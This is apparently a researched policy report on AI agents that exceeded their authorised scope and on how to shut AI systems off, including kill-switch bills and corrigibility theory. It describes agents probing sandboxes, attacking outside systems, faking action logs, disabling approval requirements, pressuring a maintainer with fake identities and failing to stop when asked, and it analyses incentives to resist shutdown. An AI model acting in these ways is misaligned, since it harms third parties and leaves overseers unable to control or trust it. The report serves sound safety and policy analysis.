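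The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the message board, where hundreds of others were working on the attack. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they caught it making errors. The instructions sound more like exam rules than an order to leave other people's computers alone, so the incident is weaker evidence about how agents would treat a plain prohibition.

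OpenAI has some evidence that better instructions help. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope systems while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model had the harness and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the plainer prompts that researchers use. The effect is large, but it comes from the company's own early work, which doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness. If one run in thirty went out of scope before, a 99% cut would still leave one in three thousand, or about 33 breaches a day for a company running 100,000 agents daily.

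The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. The agent that started the main board had been running for at least seven hours before it posted its first message, so a four-hour timer would have stopped it first. But other agents had already opened another channel by then, and agents could pass their notes to newcomers with more budget left, as this one later did. Wiping the shared server helped only briefly. OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents had built a new one by 8 July.

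A limit also needs somebody to act when an agent breaks it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In one case, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI's response relies heavily on enforced limits. It describes two separate layers of network control around high-risk agents, so that a single flaw shouldn't let them out, and further controls to stop agents from changing their own boundaries. But on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

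### Agents with an open internet connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI isolated the agents from its other systems but deliberately gave them internet access, so they broke no limit by going online. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking.

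In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The runs were therefore not independent trials, so nine out of 43 should not be read as a 21% failure rate for Mythos 5.

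It is also unclear how far these agents disobeyed. According to OpenAI's account of the test, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems outside it. But AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid manipulating people, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary with models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within its scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

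The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and missing filters. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it assumes that the models' own restraint would not be enough. AISI now takes a similar view, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It will give an agent internet access only if there is a positive reason to, and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run.

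AISI has since looked for similar conduct in simulations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released that month, carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim will later install. The Next Web gives the rates in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

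A different simulation ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by a software security company, reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, against 73 for Sol. In one flagged case Astra altered a script to get around a safeguard, and in another it turned off the requirement for a person to approve each action. The two simulations used different tasks and definitions of a breach, so their results don't contradict each other. But an inspector who had to certify that Astra stays in scope better than its predecessor could reach either answer by choosing the test.

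OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). To turn that decision into a rule, a legislator would have to specify the test, which safeguards should be on, and how many breaches to allow.

### From one company's settings to a common rule

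In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, citing the Hugging Face incident. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to work out how organisations should control the agents on their networks. The announcement, Congressman Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), says that the standards would cover how to:

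- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems
- verify who built and operates each one
- monitor agents in real time, including for behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents, while other organisations would get guidance.

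The sponsors' list includes no maximum running time or budget. It deals with knowing what agents an organisation has and being able to cut them off, both of which the organisation needs before it can enforce any limits of its own. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes Gottheimer comparing agents to cars without licence plates. Agents that could be traced to their owners, as cars are by their plates, would still need limits on what they do.

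An inventory probably wouldn't have prevented the July attack. OpenAI already knew it was running the agents, and they entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so Hugging Face would have had no reason to list them as agents. Tamper-proof logs look more useful, because an inspector who relies on logs needs to know that agents can't rewrite them. Wijk and colleagues found faked records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the fakes they found were small tests, but the agents were developing the technique to hide cheating from the scoring program.

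Gottheimer's office says that he and Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among bills that sponsors had announced but not formally introduced. WLRN thought it unlikely that anything substantive would happen soon, because the House was about to leave until after the November midterm elections. Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing down, arguing that a pause would not produce an inventory of the agents already on a hospital's network.

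NIST had begun work on agents before the bill, through its AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's stated concern, quoted in the National Law Review, is that businesses will hold back from using agents they can't trust or connect to other systems. That concern overlaps with safety, since trust depends partly on knowing what an agent is allowed to do, but a standard for connecting agents needn't limit what they do. In March 2026 a critic quoted by PYMNTS complained that NIST was responding to a fast-moving technology with more requests for information and listening sessions.

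Other proposals rely on consumer protection or lawsuits. Senator Warner's office (2026) has drafted a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, partly so that websites can tell whether an agent has its user's authority. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Reasonableness is a legal standard that courts apply case by case, so if a coding agent attacked a stranger's server, its developer might learn only in court whether a four-hour timer and a $50 budget had been reasonable safeguards.

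## What does it take to be able to shut an AI system off?

When operating limits fail, as OpenAI's did in July, somebody has to stop the system. That requires suitable controls, tested in advance, and people who will use them in time. With more capable systems, it may also depend on whether the system has a reason to interfere with the shutdown.

### Ways to stop a system

An operator can take smaller steps before shutting an AI system off completely. Anadolu Agency describes a range of them in its report on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require large developers to keep such controls ready. Developers often rent computers from a cloud provider, so the provider may also have to act.

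| Measure | What the developer needs | What the cloud provider may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | A checkpoint that every request passes through | Apply the same block if it sells the model through its own service |
| Revoke access | A list of all accounts, and access keys that staff can cancel at once | Cancel any keys that it issued itself |
| Cut computing power | A record of which machines run the model, and an order in which jobs lose them | Lower the developer's allowance or take machines back |
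| Disable one capability | A separate switch for each tool, such as web browsing | Close the matching network connections |
| Return to an earlier version | A saved copy that still works with current software | Keep enough machines free to load it |
| Stop entirely | A list of every running copy | Turn off the machines and make sure that nothing restarts them |

Refusing requests to the model can stop an agent in the middle of a job, because the harness (the software that runs the agent) sends a new request for each step. The block has to cover every request. If it covers only new sessions, agents that are already running can continue.

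Disabling one capability may not stop a model from doing the same thing another way. If a developer turns off a model's browsing tool but lets it keep running code on a machine with an internet connection, the model can write a program to fetch web pages. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the fault, and it may not, because successive versions often share training data and methods. The earlier version may also lack safeguards that the developer added later.

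Shutting an AI system off completely includes stopping the copies in training and internal testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so closing the public service would not have stopped them. Turning machines off can also destroy evidence, so the bill would require developers to preserve operational records and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) after an emergency order. None of these measures would stop a copy running on hardware that neither the developer nor its cloud provider controls.

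### Testing the controls

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey comes from Kiteworks, which sells security software and so benefits from alarming results. It covers organisations in general rather than frontier developers.

A good shutdown drill would start with harmless test agents, including one that has launched helper agents and one that has scheduled a job for later. Somebody gives the stop order at an awkward hour without warning the staff on call. The testers measure the time from the order to the final action by any agent, then wait to see whether anything restarts. The delay matters because if 10,000 agents each act every ten seconds, they take 300,000 more actions in five minutes.

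Each measure in the table needs its own test. Staff can cancel an access key and then try to use it, cut the computing allowance and see which jobs stop, or load the earlier version and measure how long it takes to answer normally. The cloud provider should take part, and at least one test should assume that an intruder has taken over the developer's administrator account.

*Human Control* (2023), a mathematical study of shutdown, distinguishes a system's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too. A shutdown drill should likewise check that the system and its subagents have stopped. The system's own message that it has stopped is weak evidence, especially if its subagents are still working.

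Operators also have to protect stop orders against forgery. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) planted fake orders to halt in data that agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check who had sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did. A company that relies on written orders to stop its agents may therefore be letting attackers stop them too. Cancelling keys or turning off machines avoids this problem because neither depends on the model reading an order, but the company then has to guard the accounts of the staff who can do these things.

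### Harm to dependent services

Suppose a bank uses a model to check card payments for fraud. If the model is shut off, the bank's software has to approve every payment unchecked, refuse them all, or switch to a simpler system. The last option is usually best, but only if the bank has kept the simpler system working.

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutoff could disrupt such workflows overnight, and could itself cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk, because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models. They advise companies to list which business processes use which models, prepare a fallback for the important ones, and avoid relying on a single supplier. However, a second supplier may not have enough computers to serve thousands of customers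 who all switch to it within the same hour.

Neither man estimates the losses, which would depend heavily on the service and the length of the stop. But if customers such as hospitals and banks have prepared to manage without a model for an hour, it is also easier for someone to order a shutdown at the first sign of trouble.

### Deciding when to stop

A shutoff condition is an event or limit, fixed in advance, at which a system must stop or be stopped. Without one, the person on duty has to weigh a danger that may not exist against a definite loss of business. OpenAI's on-call staff had to make such a judgement in June and let a flagged run continue.

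Some conditions are easy to verify but are met only after serious harm. Anadolu Agency reports that the bill's triggers include ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from an AI's unintended conduct. Tampering with a monitoring system could give an earlier warning and may leave traces in the logs. Pursuit of a goal that the developer never intended might appear even earlier, but somebody would have to decide what goal the system was pursuing, and a fixed condition should prevent that kind of argument.

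Early warnings will often be wrong. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms a year and 98 are false. Each full shutdown costs customers $20,000 in lost work. A real incident does $10,000 of damage for every minute the system keeps running, and a person needs 30 minutes to check an alarm. Pausing the system for those 30 minutes, with every job able to resume afterward, costs $1,000. The table leaves out the cost of stopping for the two real incidents, since every policy includes those stops.

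| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Damage from real incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down fully at every alarm | $1,960,000 | $0 | $1,960,000 |
| Check first, then shut down if the alarm is real | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Suspend at once, check, then resume or shut down | $98,000 | $0 | $98,000 |

Checking first costs less than shutting down at every alarm, as long as the check takes less than 98 minutes. If an incident does $1 million of damage a minute, that limit falls to 59 seconds, which is too short for a person to investigate. Suspending jobs immediately costs the least in both cases, but only because they can resume afterwards. If they can't, a suspension costs as much as a full shutdown. It is therefore worth some engineering effort to make pausing safe, even for a developer that expects most alarms to be false.

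Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. The developer will usually see an alarm first, but it loses revenue when the system stops. A government agency doesn't have that conflict, but it depends on the developer's data and will probably be slower. Software is fastest, and can reasonably make the low-stakes decision to suspend the system while leaving the higher-stakes decision to a person. A developer can also have the system stop unless someone renews its permission to run every hour. If a manager is absent or indecisive, this may interrupt the system unnecessarily, but it avoids a dangerous delay.

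### The shutdown problem

These controls work as long as the system can't interfere with them. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which doesn't represent the possibility of being turned off and has no means of preventing it. A more capable agent with internet access might copy itself to new servers, block access to its power source, or make promises and threats. Whether people could shut it down would then depend partly on its goals.

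Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask how to build a system that has no reason to resist. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they use a shutdown button as a simple case. They look for a utility function that would lead the system to:

- shut down when people press the button
- leave people free to press it
- avoid pressing it or getting others to press it
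- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
- do its normal job the rest of the time.

A designer might simply reward the system for shutting down when people press the shutdown button. Suppose the system's normal work is worth 10 points and people have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The system can give up one point of work to manipulate them, which lowers the chance to 10% or raises it to 90%. If they press the button, the system shuts down and gets a reward of *c* instead of the points for its work.

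| The system's choice | Expected points | If *c* = 5 | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 + 0.5*c* | 7.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Make a press less likely | 8.1 + 0.1*c* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.9 + 0.9*c* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

Suppose the system's normal work is worth 10 to it. If it gets a reward of 5 when someone presses the shutdown button, it does best by preventing the press. It does best by causing the press if the reward is 20, and Soares and colleagues warn that a system that can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that people will press it. With a reward of 10, the system gains nothing by influencing the decision to press the button.

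That balance fails if the work becomes worth 20 points and the reward stays at 10, because preventing a press is then worth 18.1 points and leaving the button alone is worth 15. A system that is indifferent to its button also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements.

They also reject adding penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. The system would still gain from avoiding shutdown, so it would look for a form of deception that the penalty didn't cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

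Thornley proves three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the expected-utility maximisers that Soares and colleagues studied. The first shows that, under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. The second suggests that useful agents will often have one of these preferences, because they have to discriminate between better and worse outcomes to do their jobs. The third shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will give something up now to influence the button later, and that a more patient agent will give up more.

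The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent can make one paperclip a day forever unless people shut it down tomorrow. If it values each day's paperclip at 90% of the previous day's, all its future paperclips are worth 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9 paperclips today, so it would give up as many as nine today to prevent the shutdown. At 99%, it would give up as many as 99. Making agents impatient would weaken this incentive, but it has the same drawback as crude myopic training.

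### Having no preference about how long to run

Designers can also use the theorems to look for a solution, because an agent that reliably leaves its shutdown button alone has to violate at least one of their conditions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers making five paperclips to making three if it will shut down on Tuesday either way. It has no preference between a run that ends on Tuesday and one that ends on Friday, however many paperclips it would make by Friday.

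Philosophers call preferences with gaps of this kind incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against a career in music, even if the law career paid an extra $100 a year. This differs from being exactly indifferent between the two, because the extra $100 would then make the person prefer law.

Thornley argues that an agent with no preference about how long it runs would not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. He says a competent agent never treats any length of run as impossible, so its actions only change how likely each length is, and the agent won't give anything up to make such a change. He compares the agent to a customer in an ice cream shop who is about to spin a wheel for a free flavour. A customer with no preference among the flavours has no reason to bribe the owner to bias the wheel.

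In Thornley's example, an agent whose only goal is paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to keep running for longer.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

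An ordinary maximiser compares the average number of paperclips each choice would produce, and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. It always allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip at both lengths. The argument works even if the agent's goal is as badly wrong as making paperclips, which is valuable because developers may not know what goal a model has learned. But it applies only if resisting would make the agent achieve less of its goal in a run of the same length.

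John Wentworth and David Lorell object that agents with incomplete preferences will choose some strategies even when another available strategy would be better for them whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers several theorems in reply and concludes that these agents can avoid such choices.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is more concerned about lost performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's approach to train simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and they chose the lengths about equally often. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent can reach a larger pile of coins by extending the game from two steps to five. A neutral agent does this only half the time, however large the pile is. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger, who is better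 off not having paid whether or not he goes to jail, even though not paying makes jail likely.

Thornley answers a similar comparison by arguing that the reasoning is faulty only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other. The dodger prefers freedom to jail, but the agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but its owner still doesn't get the missing coins. If designers count a flat battery as a shutdown, a delivery robot trained this way would have no reason to spend ten minutes recharging. They would have to define shutdown narrowly enough to preserve useful behavior like this.

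### What a request to stop can tell a system

Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems support fears of an existential catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. A system might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once people ask it to. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and a system that cares about people's wishes will also be reluctant to ignore them. Thornley shows that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, but Thorstad thinks it is a large step from there to agents that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

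Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have any goal that would have produced its behaviour in training. In a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown can have many equally likely counterparts that favour carrying on, so shutdown becomes improbable. Thorstad replies that agents generalise from experience, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a related argument on the grounds that how an agent would behave under most possible goals is little evidence of how it will actually behave.

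These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts. But Thorstad's argument is about existential catastrophe, and a regulator also has to worry about smaller incidents, where the system may give more weight to finishing its task than to the harm it causes.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a simple model of the idea that a shutdown carries information. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

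Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

A human who always judges correctly would approve the action if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad. Deferring to this human is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot is better off keeping its off switch, because the human uses it to block the harmful action. So the robot doesn't need an instinct to obey or a reward for shutting down.

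Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*.

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below 0.3. If the human errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6, so the robot still defers. At 40%, it is worth 3, so the robot does better by bypassing the human.

The threshold of 0.3 is also the probability that the robot is wrong to act. If wrongly acting and wrongly stopping are equally bad, the robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is confident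 and mistaken could refuse to let its operators switch it off for the same reason.

A robot has more reason to defer to a human when the possible harm from its action far outweighs the possible benefit. Suppose the robot sees a 99% chance that its action is worth +10 and a 1% chance that it causes a disaster worth −1,000. Acting at once is worth 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.99 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1, or about 7.9. This supports Thorstad's point that a system that cares about people should stop when they warn it of a catastrophe, as long as it gives the catastrophe a realistic probability.

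### Objections to the game

In the model, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If the human's old emails showed whether the action is good, reading them and then choosing would be worth the full 7 points, more than deferring to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that the robot's deference depends on its other sources of information as well as the accuracy of its beliefs. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so this is a serious problem for applying the game to them.

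Other critics have tried to fix the mathematics. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds an earlier reformulation more rigorous but criticises it for leaving out how the robot learns the human's preferences. The 2025 paper models the problem as a signalling game, in which one player's moves can reveal what that player knows.

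More realistic probabilities don't help if the robot is learning about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Its makers left it uncertain about how to produce satisfaction, but their mistake was choosing satisfaction as the goal. The usual reply is to treat people as the source of the objective itself, and *The Veto Variable* accepts that a system with well-founded uncertainty and a correct model of people would have reason to preserve their ability to correct it. But it is hard to verify that a trained model meets those conditions.

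In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less valuable to the customer. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company selling agents for complicated work would therefore sacrifice more of its product's value for this kind of safety than a company selling a simple assistant.

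### Whether current models comply

Biyani and colleagues tested seven recent models and found that they failed to comply with genuine shutdown requests in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases across three settings. The highest rate for one model in one setting was 11.7%. The models had a tool for checking that a request was genuine, and nearly all did worse without it. The tests measured whether a model would stop when asked, so they are not evidence that a model could keep running after its access key was cancelled or its machine lost power.

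Thorstad adds that the best-known earlier experiment involved no significant harm, and that clearer instructions later eliminated the resistance in three leading models. Clearer instructions take little effort and are worth having. But even if only 1% of agents keep running when told to stop, a company that runs thousands of them needs a way to shut those agents down without their cooperation.

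## Which governments have required or proposed a shutoff, and on what terms?

A developer that can shut off its models may still choose not to. Some legislators therefore want to require companies to build shutoff controls, and some also want officials to be able to order a shutoff.

The US government has already caused a shutoff without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls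 later that month. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complains that the government had to improvise with a trade measure that left no option between doing nothing and shutting the models down worldwide.

Five texts from 2024 to 2026 try to settle the terms in advance:

- The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
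- Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a means of stopping certain systems. It is the only one of the five that is law.
- U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a House bill by Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.
- The AI Emergency Button Act is a Senate bill by John Kennedy, Louisiana Republican. A News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) covers his attempt to pass it.
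- *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* is a report by California's Government Operations Agency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations, which bind nobody.

| | SB 1047 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Makers of systems with high-risk uses | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Sellers of advanced models in the US | Large frontier developers |
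| What they must build | A "full shutdown", ready before training starts | A stop button or something similar | Controls to halt the model, cut off users or shut it down | A kill switch | A shutdown plan that outsiders have tested |
| Who may order a stop | The developer | The person overseeing the system | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security | The company | The company, or the state if the company fails to act |
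| On what evidence | Conditions the developer writes down in advance | The overseer's judgement | The Secretary's finding that an incident has occurred | The company's judgement | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Appeal against an official order | No such order | No such order | To the Secretary and a federal appeals court | No such order | To a court, which could suspend the order |

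### California's first attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers, before starting any training run above the bill's threshold, to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model, modified or not, that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves. When shutting down, the developer would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

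Under the bill, each developer would have chosen its own conditions for a full shutdown. It would have had to describe them in a written safety protocol, in enough detail for a third party to check whether it had followed them, and publish the protocol with any secrets removed. The conditions would have been fixed in advance, but a company could have promised to stop only after a disaster so large that the promise was worthless. State lawyers would then have had to argue that the protocol fell short of the bill's general duty to take reasonable care, because the bill set no specific rule for when to shut down.

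Newsom's main stated objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024 was that it targeted all large models, whatever their risk, instead of high-risk models of every size, according to Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*. His stated reasons had little to do with shutdown. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that he called the bill "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public. Other critics feared that it would stifle innovation and crush open-source developers.

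Newsom's complaint was reasonable for much of the bill, since a small model that sets drug doses can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. It is weaker against the shutdown duty, which began before training, when nobody could yet test what the model could do and the planned cost was one of the few facts an inspector could have checked.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes its approach as "light-touch". Large developers must publish their safety plans, but the law doesn't specify what the plans must contain. It also omits the vetoed bill's requirement to build a full shutdown.

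### The European stop button

The EU already regulates AI by risk, the approach Newsom said he preferred. Its AI Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the maker to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure.

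The words "safe state" matter because stopping can be dangerous. A system that controls a chemical plant shouldn't freeze with a valve open. The maker has to work out beforehand how the system can stop safely, which is easier for a single product than for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses.

Article 14 gives the switch to someone close to the system, such as a recruiter who can stop a program from rejecting applicants. It gives officials no power to order an emergency stop, although other parts of the Act let regulators take products off the market. It also doesn't cover most of the systems that worry the American sponsors. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, and the Act largely exempts testing before a product goes on the market, which would probably include the test behind the Hugging Face attack. The duties for high-risk systems are among the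 last parts of the Act to take effect, and in December 2026 they did not yet apply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require that controls be built and would allow the government to order their use. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue those orders through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect computer networks.

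The bill would cover a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company with a very dangerous model and $400 million in revenue would be exempt. So would one that kept all its models in-house, because the bill covers only companies that offer a system to others. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering national security and the burden on small businesses, so coverage could change without another vote in Congress.

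The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring companies to build a graduated system, although sponsors and reporters have emphasised taking milder steps, such as slowing a model, before stopping it. Any emergency order would still have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

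The graduated system would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". The bill sets no standard of proof for that determination. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement.

### A blackout under the bill

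Suppose a developer sells an agent that schedules repairs for an electricity company. The developer spent $150 million on computing to build the underlying model, which earned it $800 million last year. One night the agent changes the settings of the program that monitors it, so that its commands no longer appear in the log. It then reroutes power through a substation its operators had told it to leave alone. The resulting blackout costs local businesses $3 million, but nobody is hurt. The next morning, an engineer discovers the cause and tells the developer.

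The developer and its model both meet the financial tests. The bill's exception for structured testing doesn't apply, because the agent was working for a paying customer. The Secretary then needs at least one of four triggers.

| Trigger | Does the blackout meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No. Nobody had told the agent to shut down. |
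| Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage | No. The damage was $3 million. |
| Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Yes, if the records show that the agent hid its commands and the log didn't simply fail. |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend | Arguably. It disobeyed an instruction involving critical infrastructure, which the bill gives as an example. |

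The developer could dispute the last trigger by arguing that the agent had the goal it was given, to get the repairs done, and only chose a forbidden way to reach it. The bill's definition starts with an unintended goal, but its examples describe disobedience and tampering, which can happen in pursuit of any goal. CISA would have to clarify this when it wrote the detailed rules. For the blackout, the concealment trigger is enough on its own, and it requires no minimum amount of harm.

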